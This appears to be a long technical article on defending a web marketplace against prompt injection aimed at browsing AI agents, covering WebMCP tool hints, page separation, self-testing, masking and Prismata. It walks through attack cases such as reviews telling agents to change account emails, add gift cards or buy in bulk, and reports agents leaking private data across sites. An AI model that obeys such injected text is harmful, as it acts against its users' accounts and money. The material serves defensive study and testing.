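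Chrome recommends keeping each tool's output to about 1,500 characters and its description to 500, to avoid triggering agents' own limits. It also advises agent builders to reject any response over their limit, because more untrusted text gives an attacker more room for a sophisticated injection. A short injection still fits in 1,500 characters, which is enough for three 500-character reviews. Zendel and colleagues cite a study of AI research tools in which about a dozen words added to a user-generated page reached 38 to 51% of the reports that used the page.

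The last item, `requestUserInteraction()`, is a function in the draft specification that lets a running tool pause and ask the user for input. Cloudflare's *WebMCP* has a working example, a hotel demo in which the booking tool waits until the user presses a "Confirm Reservation" button on the page. The pause is in the site's own code, so it does not depend on the agent respecting a label. But the button is part of the page, so an agent that can click on the page may be able to press it. Showing a confirmation that only the user can answer is a separate problem.

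### A review tool and a purchase tool

With these labels, the marketplace could register its review tool and its purchase tool as follows:

```
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "get_reviews",
  description: "Returns customer reviews of one product.",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: { productId: { type: "string" } },
    required: ["productId"]
  },
  annotations: { readOnlyHint: true, untrustedContentHint: true },
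  execute: async ({ productId }) => fetchReviews(productId)
});

await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "place_order",
  description: "Buys the items in the basket with the saved card.",
  inputSchema: { type: "object", properties: {} },
  annotations: { readOnlyHint: false, consequentialHint: true },
  execute: async () => confirmThenPay()
});
```

Here `fetchReviews` and `confirmThenPay` stand for the marketplace's own code. `fetchReviews` should cut its result to the recommended length. `confirmThenPay` should ask the user before charging the card and then return only an order number. The usual order summary would include the seller's title for the lamp, so if the purchase tool returned that instead, it would need `untrustedContentHint` too.

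The untrusted-content label applies to a tool's whole output, not to individual fields. If a single `get_product` tool returned the price, stock level, seller's description and reviews, it would have to carry the label, and the agent could not tell which parts the site vouches for. It is better to have one tool for prices and stock, which the site has checked, and another for reviews. Chrome for Developers (2026) already recommends single-purpose tools because they make it easier for agents to choose the right one.

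Under the same advice, a tool's name should show whether it starts an action or completes it. A tool called `place_order` should buy the lamp, and one that only opens the checkout page should have a name such as `start_checkout`. Shopify, which hosts online shops, chose the more cautious design. Its `proceed_to_checkout` tool takes the shopper to the checkout with the current basket but doesn't complete the purchase, according to Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites*.

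The marketplace should not offer a tool for changing the account's email address. An agent may still be able to change it without one, because ChatGPT, for example, can click and type instead when a page has no suitable tool.

Someone has to keep the labels correct as the site changes. Search Engine Journal's *The WebMCP Tools You Expose To Agents Can Be Used To Hijack Them* says that web and marketing teams will probably add most tools without a security specialist. If the marketplace forgets `readOnlyHint`, a cautious agent assumes the tool may change something and asks the user an unnecessary question. Forgetting `untrustedContentHint` is more serious, because the agent then receives the reviews with no warning. A sensible house rule is to set the untrusted label on every new tool and remove it only after someone has checked the output against the inventory.

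### Hints bind no agent

WebMCP doesn't require an agent to act on a hint. An example extension from Chrome's developers, which imitates an agent for testing, always trusts the hints (Chrome for Developers, 2026). A real agent has good reason to be more careful, since a malicious site can mark a payment tool as read-only.

Hints about actions are the easier kind to use well because ordinary program code can act on them. If a tool carries `consequentialHint`, the harness can stop and ask the user, whatever the model has read. Members of the group that drafts WebMCP made a similar point at a meeting on 14 May (W3C, *WebML CG Teleconference*, 2026). One participant said the hints were not meant for the model, which is a less trusted part of such systems. Another pointed out that an agent could use them to select only read-only tools for a research task.

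`untrustedContentHint` labels text, and much of its effect depends on the model. Chrome for Developers tells agent builders to explain the hint in the model's fixed instructions and to mark off the labelled output, a technique called spotlighting. The simpler method puts tags around the text, but an attacker may defeat it by guessing the closing tag. The stronger method converts the text to Base64, which encodes it as letters, digits and symbols. This prevents the attacker from faking a tag but uses about 33% more tokens. The model must still decode and read the review, and may obey instructions in it. The guidance gives no measurements for either method, and the role-confusion experiments give a reason for doubt because tags did little to stop models from mistaking user-sounding text for the user's.

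A harness can also use the label without relying on the model, by restricting what the agent may do after it reads labelled text. The label is most useful to agents built this way. It doesn't help an agent that ignores WebMCP and reads the page directly, because the label is attached to the tool, not to the review on the page. Marking reviews in the DOM would need a different mechanism.

### A draft that is still changing

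WebMCP is not yet a standard, and the Web Machine Learning Community Group's specification, *WebMCP*, states that it is not on the standards track of the W3C, the body that publishes many of the web's standards. Agile Brand Guide dates the current draft to 26 August 2026 and lists engineers from Google and Microsoft as its editors. In June the group began moving the work to a W3C working group, which can produce standards, and asked other W3C groups to review it. According to the minutes of a W3C meeting on 20 August, neither the architecture group nor the privacy group had given its verdict, and the threat model, which sets out the attacks the design must withstand, was still a draft.

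The hints are among the less settled parts. At the May meeting, members debated whether to label actions as reversible, destructive or consequential. Drafting an email is reversible and sending one isn't, but they found a calendar invitation to other people harder to classify. One member worried that sites would apply "consequential" too loosely, and the group decided only to collect use cases. Chrome's September guidance nevertheless recommends `consequentialHint`. Chromium (2026), the open-source project behind Chrome, has a file that defines tool labels for its debugging interface. One 2026 version of that file has entries for read-only tools and untrusted content but none for consequential actions. A marketplace should check that the browser it is testing passes the hint on to the agent.

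Members also saw ways a site could abuse `requestUserInteraction()`, for instance by repeatedly demanding the user's attention. In the current design, the page handles the interaction and the agent receives only the final result. The group agreed to design something more structured.

Browser support is limited. Chrome offers WebMCP from version 149 through an origin trial, which lets a registered site use an experimental feature with its real visitors. *WebMCP*, an unofficial community guide, also lists a trial in Microsoft Edge. According to the W3C minutes, Mozilla's participant said in June that Mozilla had no strong opinion on the proposal but that it made sense to advance it. Mozilla's source code includes a shared test of the labels, Web Platform Tests' *WebMCP*, and records four expected problems for it, which suggests that Firefox doesn't support the labels yet.

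Sites and agents began using WebMCP in earnest in August. Shopify put ten tools on every shop built with Liquid, its template language. On 25 August OpenAI added support to the browser in its ChatGPT desktop app, except in Enterprise and Edu workspaces. ChatGPT asks the user to confirm purchases, deletions, changes to account settings, messages and the sharing of personal information, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Adds WebMCP Site Tools To ChatGPT’s Browser*. It also runs a safety review on each tool call, but this does not guarantee that a site or its responses are trustworthy. The article does not report whether ChatGPT uses `untrustedContentHint`. Until agent makers publish how their agents treat the hint, a site can find out only by testing.

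### Planting harmless instructions in every field

A marketplace can test itself by placing a harmless instruction in each field of its inventory and watching which instructions agents follow. It should do this on a private copy of the site with test accounts and no real cards, because on the live site customers' agents would read the instructions too.

Each test instruction needs its own code so that developers can tell which field the agent obeyed. An instruction in the review text might ask any AI reading it to open a help page whose address ends in "review-07", while one in the display name might use "name-02". If the server's log shows a visit to "name-02", the agent followed the instruction in the display name. Asking the agent to open a page is a better test than asking it to mention a word, because opening the page shows that it will act on the text. Short fields need short instructions,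 and instructions in photographs need to appear as visible words.

The developers then give several agents ordinary tasks, such as finding the best-reviewed lamp under $40, and run each task many times. They also run the tasks without the planted text to check whether agents open those help pages for some other reason. For each field, they record how often the code reached the model and, when it did, how often the agent followed the instruction. If the alt text never reaches the model, the developers can focus on other fields for that agent. If the review text always reaches the model and the agent often follows the instruction, they can add a label or filter and repeat the runs to see whether either rate falls.

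Site developers can inspect a tool's output without involving a model. Cloudflare's instructions show how to choose a tool in Chrome's developer panel, enter its inputs and read what it returns. This is a quick way to find a tool that lacks the untrusted label but returns a planted code. Developers can also run Chrome's example extension with the labels switched on and then off to see what the labels achieve with one agent that trusts them. The result is roughly the best a site can hope for from that model.

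A run of good results needs careful reading. If an agent ignores an instruction in all of n independent runs, the true rate at which it obeys could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is about 14% after 20 runs and 1% after 300. Even 1% is a lot on a busy product page.

The bound also applies only to the wording tested, and the MUZZLE experiments showed how much an attacker can gain by revising it. The developers should therefore rewrite any test instructions that agents don't follow, or generate new ones with a tool such as Promptfoo, an open-source program that Chrome's guidance recommends to agent builders. They should repeat the whole test whenever the site adds a field or a major agent changes its model. An instruction containing a code cannot measure the effect of fake warnings, so to test those, the developers can plant an invented complaint about one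 test product and count how often agents stop recommending it.

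## What does moving payments and account settings to separate pages achieve?

If payments and account settings are on separate pages, an agent reading a stranger's review has no payment button on the same page. It can still open those pages later with the review in its context window. Separation is more effective when the sensitive pages are on their own host, contain no text from strangers, and open in a new agent context without the reviews.

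Large websites already keep strangers' content away from users' accounts, because malicious scripts posed a similar problem long before browsing agents existed.

### Scripts hidden in posts

In a cross-site scripting (XSS) attack, someone puts their own code on another site's page, and visitors' browsers run it. *Cross-Site Scripting (XSS)*, from the textbook for UC Berkeley's CS 161 security course, gives the example of a Facebook post that contains a script. If Facebook stores the post without checking it, every browser that opens the post runs the script. The script can then do anything on Facebook that the logged-in visitor can do.

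The script can do this because it appears on the marketplace's own site. Browsers follow the same-origin policy, which *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011) set out as an internet standard. Two addresses have the same origin if their scheme, host and port all match. A script from one origin generally can't read another origin's data, but browsers don't isolate pages within an origin from each other. A script in a marketplace review could therefore read a visitor's marketplace account, which the same script couldn't do from the attacker's own site.

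Sites commonly escape what users post by replacing the characters that begin HTML code. For example, `<` becomes `&lt;`, so the browser displays a posted script as text instead of running it. Deleting forbidden tags is less reliable. The textbook shows that an attacker can write one script tag inside another, so that deleting the inner tag assembles the outer one. A site can also send a content security policy, a list of the addresses its pages may load scripts from. The browser then refuses to run a script that someone typed into a review.

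### Why Google and GitHub moved users' files

Some sites have to publish whole files from their users, and these are harder to clean than text. *Content hosting for the modern web* (Zalewski, 2012) describes how attackers could get a browser to treat a seemingly harmless image or document as HTML and run a script inside it. Google tried cleaning the files, but this was often not enough. For example, its security team made images that still contained a chosen string of text after Google's software had re-encoded them. Google therefore moved its riskier files to separate origins, mostly under googleusercontent.com. A script in one of those files poses almost no threat to Google's applications or login cookies, because it runs in a different origin.

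GitHub, which hosts software projects, also publishes websites that its users build. In April 2013 it moved these sites from addresses ending in github.com to addresses ending in github.io. GitHub (2013) gave two reasons for the move. Scripts on users' sites could write cookies for github.com, although they could not read them. An attacker could also set up a site at an address such as account-security.github.com and ask visitors for their passwords. GitHub had no evidence that either weakness had led to a compromised account.

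GitHub's *Yummy cookies across domains* (2013) explains that GitHub needed a different domain because a different host under github.com did not solve the cookie problem. A cookie is data that a browser stores for a site and sends back with each request, often to show that the user has logged in. A user's site could set a cookie for the whole github.com domain, and requests to GitHub's servers did not identify which host had set it. The servers could filter out simple forgeries, but a script could set 180 cookies, Chrome's limit at the time, pushing out the genuine ones so that a fake could replace them.

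Separate domains have drawbacks. They don't share the main site's login cookies, which makes it hard to show a private file only to the right person (Google, 2023). An attacker can also use one file on the separate domain to attack other users' files there. Google now serves files that could contain scripts from random subdomains that browsers treat as separate sites. Images and downloads can stay on an ordinary domain if the server sends headers that prevent the browser from running them.

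### Ordinary sentences pass through

The lamp review, with its request that agents change the account's email address, gets past all of these defences. Escaping leaves its ordinary words unchanged. It contains no script for a content security policy to block, a point *Mind the Web* (2025) makes about attacks on web agents in general. Putting the review in a frame from another domain would stop a script in the frame from reaching the rest of the page, but if the harness captures the frame's text, the model still receives the review along with the rest of the page.

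*Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) calls the new attack "Cross-Site Prompting". It resembles cross-site scripting, in which the browser runs a stranger's code with the site's authority, except that the agent follows a stranger's words with the user's authority, which is usually broader. Comet, for example, opened Gmail and read a login code, which a script planted on Reddit could not have done.

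Browsers decide what content may do partly by its type, so an HTML document has the full authority of its origin and an image has none. Many sites rely on this when they publish users' content only in restricted types. Barth's standard warns designers of new web features not to give authority to content regardless of its type, because doing so could make existing sites vulnerable. The warning also applies to AI agents, because an agent that obeys a sentence in a review or photograph gives that content authority that the browser does not. A marketplace that has escaped its reviews correctly for years can therefore become vulnerable without any change to its code.

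### Four routes from a review to a sensitive action

Villa and colleagues distinguish the place where an attacker puts text from the action the attacker wants. On the marketplace, the text in a lamp review can lead to a sensitive action by four routes:

1. The review and the button are on one page. The lamp's page has a "Buy now" button that charges the saved card, and the review tells the agent to set the quantity to 20 and press it.
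2. The agent read the review earlier. It compares five lamps and goes to the checkout, as the user asked. One of the reviews told it to add a gift card for the reviewer before paying.
3. The review sends the agent to the sensitive page. The user asked only for a comparison of lamps, but the review tells the agent to open the account settings and change the email address.
4. The agent saves the review's text in its memory, meaning notes that some agents keep between sessions. A week later the user asks it to update a delivery address, and the saved note tells it to change the email address too.

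Separate pages prevent only attacks that rely on the review and the button being on the same page. If payment requires a visit to the checkout, the agent can't buy 20 lamps from the page where it reads the reviews. The attack then needs an extra step, which the agent may fail to carry out or the harness may block.

An agent keeps the text it has read when it moves to another page. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents carry private data from one site to another. The agent first handled private data on an invented page, such as a shopping account with a cart and recent orders. It then did an ordinary task on an imitation of another site that contained a planted request for the data. The open-source browser BrowserOS, running GPT-5.4, wrote the requested shopping data into the imitation Reddit page in 42% of runs and into a Google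 form in every run. Without the planted text, agents that visited the pages one after another did not leak the data.

In this experiment, the private data was on the earlier page and the planted text was on the later one. The percentages therefore don't measure how often a review on an earlier page causes an action on a later one. But both attacks depend on the agent keeping what it has read as it moves between pages, and the experiment shows that agents can act on that material after leaving the site it came from.

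Separate pages don't prevent an agent from following a link or typing an address. In the Comet attack, the agent read a comment on Reddit and then acted on several other pages, so even having the text and the target on unrelated sites did not stop the attack. The marketplace's settings page, like those of most shops, is already separate from its product reviews, and the lamp review that asks for a new email address relies on the agent going to that page.

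Separating pages makes no difference to the memory route, because the agent brings the instruction back from its own notes. A reader commenting on *AI Agents Security*, a blog post about agents in shops, argues that asking an agent to list drills without complaints of overheating is fine as a single request. If the same session then handles the account or the cart, however, the reader considers it "wide open", and keeping the agent's state for longer makes the injection persistent. The reader offers no experiment to support this. A marketplace can't control what a visitor's agent saves, but the agent's developer can prevent it from saving notes after it has read reviews, or show each note to the user first.

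### Paths and hosts

Separation is stronger if the browser or harness can check it. Many controls for agents work by origin, following the policy browsers already apply to scripts. An origin does not include the path, the part of the address after the host, so shop.example/reviews and shop.example/checkout have the same origin.

Barth gives a university as an example. Students publish pages at example.edu/~student/, and because only the path differs, all the students share an origin. The grading application is safer at grades.example.edu, which is a different origin. A marketplace has similar choices for its checkout, assuming that every page uses the same scheme and port:

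| Address of the checkout | Same origin as shop.example/reviews? | Can one login cookie cover both? |
|---|---|---|
| shop.example/checkout | Yes | Yes |
| pay.shop.example | No | Yes, if the site sets it for the whole domain |
| shop-pay.example | No | No |

SOPGuard, a control that Wang and colleagues built into BrowserOS, illustrates the difference. It labels everything an agent reads with the origin it came from, and requires the user's approval before the agent writes any of it into a page with a different origin. Suppose an agent takes the reviewer's email address from shop.example/reviews and tries to enter it in the settings form. If the form is at shop.example/settings, the origins match and the agent can enter the address without approval. If the form is at account.shop.example, the user must approve it first. This is an inference from how such controls work, because the researchers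 did not compare these two layouts.

A control that checks the whole address could also distinguish the paths. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes ceLLMate, a system in which site operators list which request patterns correspond to which actions. Barth considered it ineffective to grant a privilege to one page but not another in the same origin, because content on the second page can usually get the privilege anyway. That argument is about browser content such as scripts. A review's text can only act through the agent, so a harness that checks every request could enforce a rule based on paths. The site would first have to describe its addresses, while any browser can recognise a different host without such a description.

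A separate host does not stop every harmful action, even with SOPGuard running. Pressing "Pay now" on pay.shop.example may not trigger SOPGuard's check, because it need not write any data from the reviews. Zverev and colleagues tested SOPGuard on five models with 56 attacks, 26 of which took place within a single origin. Between 53.2% and 73.2% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. The test assumed a worst case in which planted text gives the attacker control of the model's choices, so a real agent might resist some of them. A marketplace that moves its checkout to another host therefore also depends on the browser to limit where an agent may click and type, as Chrome's origin sets are designed to do.

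GitHub needed a new domain because its users could run scripts. If the marketplace escapes reviewers' text properly, they can't run scripts, so a subdomain such as pay.shop.example should be enough for a control that works by origin. A subdomain also keeps the marketplace's recognisable name. If customers and agents get used to paying at a separate domain such as shop-pay.example, a reviewer may find it easier to pass off shop-payments.example as genuine.

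If the marketplace sets one login cookie for its whole domain, an agent that reaches the payment host is already logged in there. The marketplace can instead give the payment host its own cookie and ask the user to log in again before paying.

### Keeping strangers' text off the sensitive pages

A checkout page on its own host can still contain instructions from strangers in the seller's product title, a row of recommended products or an advertisement. Many sites also use the same header on every page, with previews of new messages and the senders' display names. An agent that opens the settings page to change a delivery address would read those previews along with the form.

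The marketplace should leave reviews, messages and recommendations out of its checkout and settings pages, and use a plain header without notifications. The lamp's title is harder to remove because buyers need to see what they are paying for. The marketplace could write its own description from details it has checked, such as "Table lamp, item 48213, $38". This takes some work across a large catalogue, and two lamps from the same seller may get nearly identical descriptions.

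The separate pages should also leave out third-party frames. In another test by Wang and colleagues, the user asked BrowserOS to summarise a page and write the summary in a text box on it. The page contained a frame from another origin with private information. With each of three models, the agent copied information from the frame into the text box in every run, even though there was no attacker. The agent treated the frame as part of the page around it, as a person might.

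Shops often make one exception for a frame where a payment company collects the card number, so the shop never handles it. The marketplace can keep that frame and remove the others, as long as the payment company does not show advertisements or other people's text inside it.

### Links that only open pages

A separate checkout page offers little protection if an agent can place an order without visiting it. Suppose the marketplace has an address, shop.example/buy?item=48213, that places the order as soon as someone opens it while logged in. To trigger a purchase, a reviewer then only has to persuade the agent to open that link, and agents open links all the time.

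By long-standing convention, opening a web address should only fetch a page, and changes should require the user to submit a form. A marketplace should follow this convention everywhere, including in the links it emails. A link for confirming a new email address should open a page with a button, and the address should change only when someone presses the button. An agent can press the button too, but this separation lets the harness treat submitting a form differently from opening a page.

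A harness can't yet rely on sites to follow the rule. Zverev and colleagues point out that the same click command may follow a link or delete an account, and the harness can't reliably predict which. Their system, SPIDES, therefore treats any click or navigation on a site where the user may have an account as potentially harmful. It treats filling in a form without submitting it as less dangerous, on the assumption that a site does nothing important until the user submits the form. Some settings pages break this assumption by saving each change as soon as the user makes it. Adding a "Save changes" button fixes this and also protects people from accidental changes.

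### Starting the checkout in a fresh context

None of these changes removes a review that the agent has already read. For that, the agent's developer has to start the checkout in a new context window. With the lamp, this could work as follows:

1. The shopping agent reads the reviews and chooses a lamp.
2. It passes a product number and a quantity to ordinary program code, which checks that the product exists, costs less than $40 and is a single item.
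3. The code starts a new context containing the user's original request and the checked order, without any of the earlier pages.
4. The agent in the new context opens the checkout and completes the purchase.

The agent that pays never sees the request for a gift card in the review. If the shopping agent could pass on a written summary, the summary might repeat the request. The paying agent's new context should also start without saved notes, because they might contain the request too.

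The reviews can still influence which lamp the agent buys, because the product number comes from the agent that read them. A fresh context also helps only if the checkout page is clean. If the seller's product title on that page contains an instruction, the new agent will read it.

The new agent may know too little. If the user said halfway through the task that the lamp is a present and needs wrapping, the developer's code has to pass this on from the user's own message, not from the shopping agent's summary of it. A marketplace can build its own shopping assistant this way but can't make visitors' agents do the same. *AI Agents Security* mentions plans to let developers nest agents, so that one agent filters products by their reviews and another makes the recommendation.

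### What separation costs

Shoppers want to read reviews near the buy button, and shops want them to buy before they lose interest. The marketplace can leave "Add to basket" beside the reviews, since a wrong item in the basket costs nothing until someone pays. But it would have to remove any button on the product page that charges a saved card immediately, so customers who like buying with one click would lose that option whether or not they use an agent.

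Separate hosts may also lead to more interruptions. Of the 56 ordinary tasks that Zverev and colleagues used, 22 required information to move between origins. SOPGuard asked for approval only 0.22 times per completed task on average, but the researchers had not put their shop's checkout on a separate host. If a marketplace does this, an agent that copies anything from a product page into the checkout is moving information between origins. Users who see a warning each time may stop reading it.

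Some services can separate very little. An email program shows messages from strangers and lets the user reply to them, and sending a reply is a sensitive action. The provider can move password changes and forwarding rules elsewhere, but it can't put the reply button far from the message. A bank can move customer messages to another page, but its list of transactions still includes the references that other people typed when they sent money. On a marketplace, a buyer's message may contain an offer, and the seller needs to see the message when accepting or refusing it. Services like these have to get most of their protection from limits on what the agent reads or does.

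### Why not allow only trusted sites?

A site's layout still matters under the simpler proposal of letting agents use only reputable sites, because those sites also publish strangers' text. *AI Injection Attacks*, a text/plain post by Eric Lawrence, who works on Microsoft's service for blocking dangerous sites, makes this point against a list of "known good" sites. He adds that his team has no list of trustworthy sites. The closest it has is a list of popular sites that are unlikely to host phishing, malware or technical support scams, and these can still carry comments and advertisements.

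Such a list could miss most of the attacks in the test set from Zverev and colleagues. Only 11 of the 56 attacks came from a website that the attacker ran, while 29 were in posts by users of trusted sites and 16 were in third-party frames on trusted pages. The researchers chose this mix, so it does not show how common each kind of attack is on the web. But a list that includes Reddit, GitHub and a large marketplace allows content from anyone who can post on those sites.

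A list still helps against pages that belong entirely to an attacker, such as the false login pages in the LoginTrap experiments and the fake documentation that Zscaler found. It can also stop a review on a trusted site from sending the agent to such a page, but it can't stop the review from sending the agent to the marketplace's own settings page, which is also on the list.

SPIDES uses a list of trusted origins more narrowly, to decide which site operators to believe when they label parts of their own pages as trusted or untrusted. Reviews on a listed site remain untrusted. If the user leaves out a site where they have an account, SPIDES treats the private data there as public and no longer recognises a purchase as a sensitive action. If the user includes a malicious site, its operator can label the attacker's text as trusted.

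## How can an agent use a page without reading what strangers wrote on it?

An agent can do much of its work from a page's own buttons, menus and prices, without reading reviews or messages. Two research systems published in 2026 take advantage of this. Untrusted Content Masking hides strangers' text from the agent and lets a second model answer narrow questions about it. Prismata lets the agent read the text its task requires but disables buttons the task doesn't need. Both make it harder for text in a lamp review to get the agent to change an account's email address, but dishonest reviews can still influence which lamp it buys.

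### What a click does depends on the page

A call such as `send_email(to, subject, body)` is easy to check because it shows what will happen and who will receive the message. But a browsing agent usually returns only something like `click(1582)`, which could log the user in or delete data, as Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues note in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026).

To find out what element 1582 does, a program or model has to examine the page around it, and that page may contain the attacker's text. Villa and colleagues call this the "web entanglement problem". If a model reads the whole lamp page to decide which buttons are safe, the attacker can use a review to try to persuade it that the account settings are part of the purchase.

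Both systems build on the dual-LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. As *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes it, one model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted data, and a second, quarantined model reads the data but can only return values. In Willison's version, the planning model can't read those values either. It can pass an email summary to the user without reading it, but it can't choose a lamp based on reviews, because that requires knowing something about their content.

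In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the planning model see values of a few restricted types: numbers, yes or no, and choices from a fixed list. None can hold a sentence such as "change the email address". In their shopping agent, the quarantined model turns each review into two integers, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. They report that the attack success rate fell to zero in all three test applications. But the developer must choose these fields in advance, and the agent still needs a safe way to see the rest of the page.

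### Placeholders and a quarantined model

Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, hide the untrusted parts of a page before the agent sees it. Their system works as follows:

1. The site's owner adds the attribute `data-untrusted="true"` to each element that contains untrusted content, along with a readable name such as "review".
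2. A script hides the text and images in those elements and shows placeholders such as "id: review:3" instead. It also masks any labelled elements that the page adds later.
3. The agent works from screenshots of the masked page and clicks as usual. It can click a placeholder that is a link or button, but this does not reveal the hidden text.
4. If the task depends on hidden text, the agent sends the quarantined model a placeholder's ID, a question and the type of answer it wants.
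5. The quarantined model reads that one element and writes a short explanation and an answer. Program code discards the explanation and passes on the answer only if it has the requested type.

The answer can be yes or no, a date, a whole or decimal number within a range the agent sets, or one of up to ten options the agent lists. The agent can query each element at most five times per task.

These labels go on the page itself, unlike WebMCP's hints. Masking also covers photographs, so it hides an instruction written on a reviewer's picture of the lamp.

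Nikolić and colleagues assume that an attacker completely controls the output of any model that reads the attacker's text. They therefore expect the quarantined model to fail, and they protect the agent by limiting what that model can pass on. Five answers, each chosen from a list of ten options, have 100,000 possible combinations, too few to encode an arbitrary sentence. A whole number could carry more, because the paper describes no upper limit. However, the agent would have to decode the number into text before obeying it, and the agent's fixed instructions forbid extracting free text letter by letter.

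This protects only against injections that reach the agent through masked elements. The researchers assume that the site's owner is honest, has labelled every untrusted element and has prevented cross-site scripting. They suggest using the system with a list of trusted sites and relying on other defences elsewhere. They defend the assumption by citing an estimate that half of all internet traffic goes to 3,000 domains, mostly run by established organisations with good reason to keep their own content honest.

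### What agents can still do with masked pages

The researchers built ten test sites, including a shop, a bank, a forum and an email service, and set ten tasks on each. Half of the 100 tasks, such as filtering a list of products, needed only trusted content. The others, such as replying to a particular person's email, depended on masked text. The researchers ran the tasks three times with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as the agent. In both halves, all three models completed about as many tasks with masking as without it.

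The median cost of a task was 1.05 to 1.84 times higher with masking. Most of the extra cost came from tasks that required questions to the quarantined model. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, and the researchers think hiding clutter helped the agent find the right controls. For example, an agent that can't read a long list of items has more reason to use the site's filter.

They also tested 41 kinds of task on GitLab's real software, after adding labels by hand. The agents still completed most of them, but some tasks needed text that a restricted answer can't contain, such as a contributor's full name or the feature requested in an issue. For these, the researchers let the quarantined model return text if the user first read and approved it. With this option, the agents completed as many tasks as they did without masking, but the user was responsible for spotting any injection in the text.

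None of these pages contained injections, so the results measure only how much masking interferes with ordinary work. To support their security claims, the researchers rely mainly on the design, but they also report a test in the paper's appendix. They took twelve attacker goals from the WASP benchmark and rewrote the attacks, because the originals no longer worked on recent models. They also changed the user's task so that the agent had to use the text containing the injection. The agent had to find out whether an issue mentioned critical data loss and post one of two comments depending on the answer.

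| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| A warning in the agent's instructions | 8% |
| Masking | 0% |
| Masking, with the attacked element wrongly labelled as trusted | 6% |

The agent was Claude Sonnet 4, and without a defence it obeyed only about two of the twelve attacks. A result of zero in such a small test is weak evidence on its own, but it fits the design, in which the agent never receives the injected text. The last row matters more for a marketplace that might forget to label a field. With one label missing, the attack success rate rose to about the same level as with a simple warning. The researchers suggest that it stayed below 17% because the agent's instructions still included a warning about malicious content.

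### Who labels the page?

A site's owner may not need many labels. The researchers covered all untrusted regions on GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit with 15 to 30 CSS selectors per site. A CSS selector is a pattern that matches elements by their tag, class or other attributes, so one selector can cover every review on every product page. A marketplace could write its selectors from the inventory of fields that outsiders can fill in.

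For sites that add no labels, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the selectors. They first replaced all text on the page with its length, as in "[text:length:79]", and removed link addresses and image descriptions that might contain outsiders' words. The model received only tags, class names and similar structure, so an injection in a review couldn't influence it. After its first attempt, the model checked for anything it had missed.

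The researchers compared the model's selectors with their own, counting types of element, such as "review text", rather than individual elements. Each row below breaks down the types that the researchers, the model, or both marked as untrusted.

| Site | Both marked | Only the model marked | The model missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking.com | 78.4% | 15.8% | 5.8% |
| Reddit | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0% |
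| GitLab | 72.4% | 19.2% | 8.5% |

The corresponding F1 scores, which combine both kinds of error into a number from 0 to 1, are 0.879, 0.997 and 0.840. The model missed about 7% of the untrusted types on Booking.com and 10% of those on GitLab, although Nikolić and colleagues describe the number of missed types as low. An attacker needs only one missed type that accepts free text. Automatic labels can therefore reduce the number of places where an injection works, but they don't give the guarantee that complete labels would. Unnecessary masking does less harm, because the agent can still ask about what is hidden.

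Site owners may also have reasons to label dishonestly. W3C's *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025) records a November 2025 meeting on agents, where one participant said that a publisher who dislikes AI agents would want to mark all its articles as untrusted and all its advertisements as trusted. Another participant saw no problem with hints that steer agents away from content. A third replied that a site could use them to withhold the information the user wanted, and imagined a shop that marks its real price as unsafe and offers agents a "safe" button with a higher one. The marketplace may be most tempted to leave sponsored listings unlabelled, since sellers pay for agents to see them.

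### How Prismata decides which buttons to disable

Villa and colleagues designed Prismata for sites that have no labels. It runs between the browser and the agent, and uses four parts to give the agent a filtered text description of each page.

The action gate checks each button, link and form field separately. It takes the element's critical path, which is the chain of elements from the root of the DOM to that element. For the marketplace's settings link, this might be the page, the header, the account menu and the link itself. A model receives only this path and the user's task, and determines whether the task requires the element. Buying a lamp doesn't require account settings, so the model should disable the link. The review with the request for a new email address is outside the path, so it can't influence the decision.

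Some paths do pass through strangers' content, such as when a "Reply" button is inside a review. For these, Prismata uses a method based on the Biba model, a set of rules from 1977 for protecting trusted data from less trusted data. It works down the page one layer at a time. At each layer, Prismata gives an AI model an element and everything above it, but nothing inside or beside it. The AI model labels the content as belonging to the site's developer, a user, a seller or an outside company, and Prismata fixes that label before revealing the next layer. No element can have a more trusted label than the element that contains it, so text inside a review can't raise its own trust level. If a class name such as "review-card" or a label such as "Customer reviews" marks the start of users' content, Prismata treats everything inside as users' content without inspecting it further.

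A third model receives only the user's task and decides which kinds of content the task needs. Cancelling a subscription requires no content from outsiders, so Prismata removes all of it. Choosing a lamp by its reviews requires content from other users, so the reviews stay, but the agent can only read them.

Ordinary program code then enforces the result. For an element e, the agent gets the lower of the two permissions:

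cap(e) = min(cap_gate(e), cap_Biba(e))

cap_gate is the permission from the action gate, and cap_Biba is the permission from the layer-by-layer labels. The code deletes content the task doesn't need and removes the identifiers of elements that the agent may only read. If the agent tries to click one of these elements, the code rejects the action before it reaches the browser. The code repeats this process after every action because the page may have changed.

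An attacker has to defeat both checks to raise an element's permission. The attacker's text must be on the path to the button, and nothing earlier on the path can show that it came from an outsider. Villa and colleagues tried to measure how often pages allow this.

### From 90,408 pieces of text to 15

They collected 5,664 pages, half from popular sites in Common Crawl and half from Mind2Web, a set of recorded browsing tasks. One language model identified content from outsiders, and another looked for earlier signs that it was coming. They found 90,408 paths to untrusted content and narrowed them down:

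- 1,086 of them (1.2%) led to something an agent could click or fill in.
- 94 of these (0.10% of the total) had no earlier sign of untrusted content.
- 15 (0.017%) remained after the researchers excluded ordinary links.

They excluded links because opening a link on the same site should not change anything, and links to other sites were outside the kind of attack they studied. The first reason holds only if the site follows that convention.

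The percentages are shares of pieces of content, but an attacker can choose which page to target. The 94 paths could be on as many as 94 of the 5,664 pages, or about one page in 60. If a marketplace's product template had one such path, every product page would have it. The figures also depend on how accurately the two models annotated the pages. The number of sites is inconsistent too, with more than 1,500 in the paper's introduction but 2,832 domains from Common Crawl alone in its description of the method.

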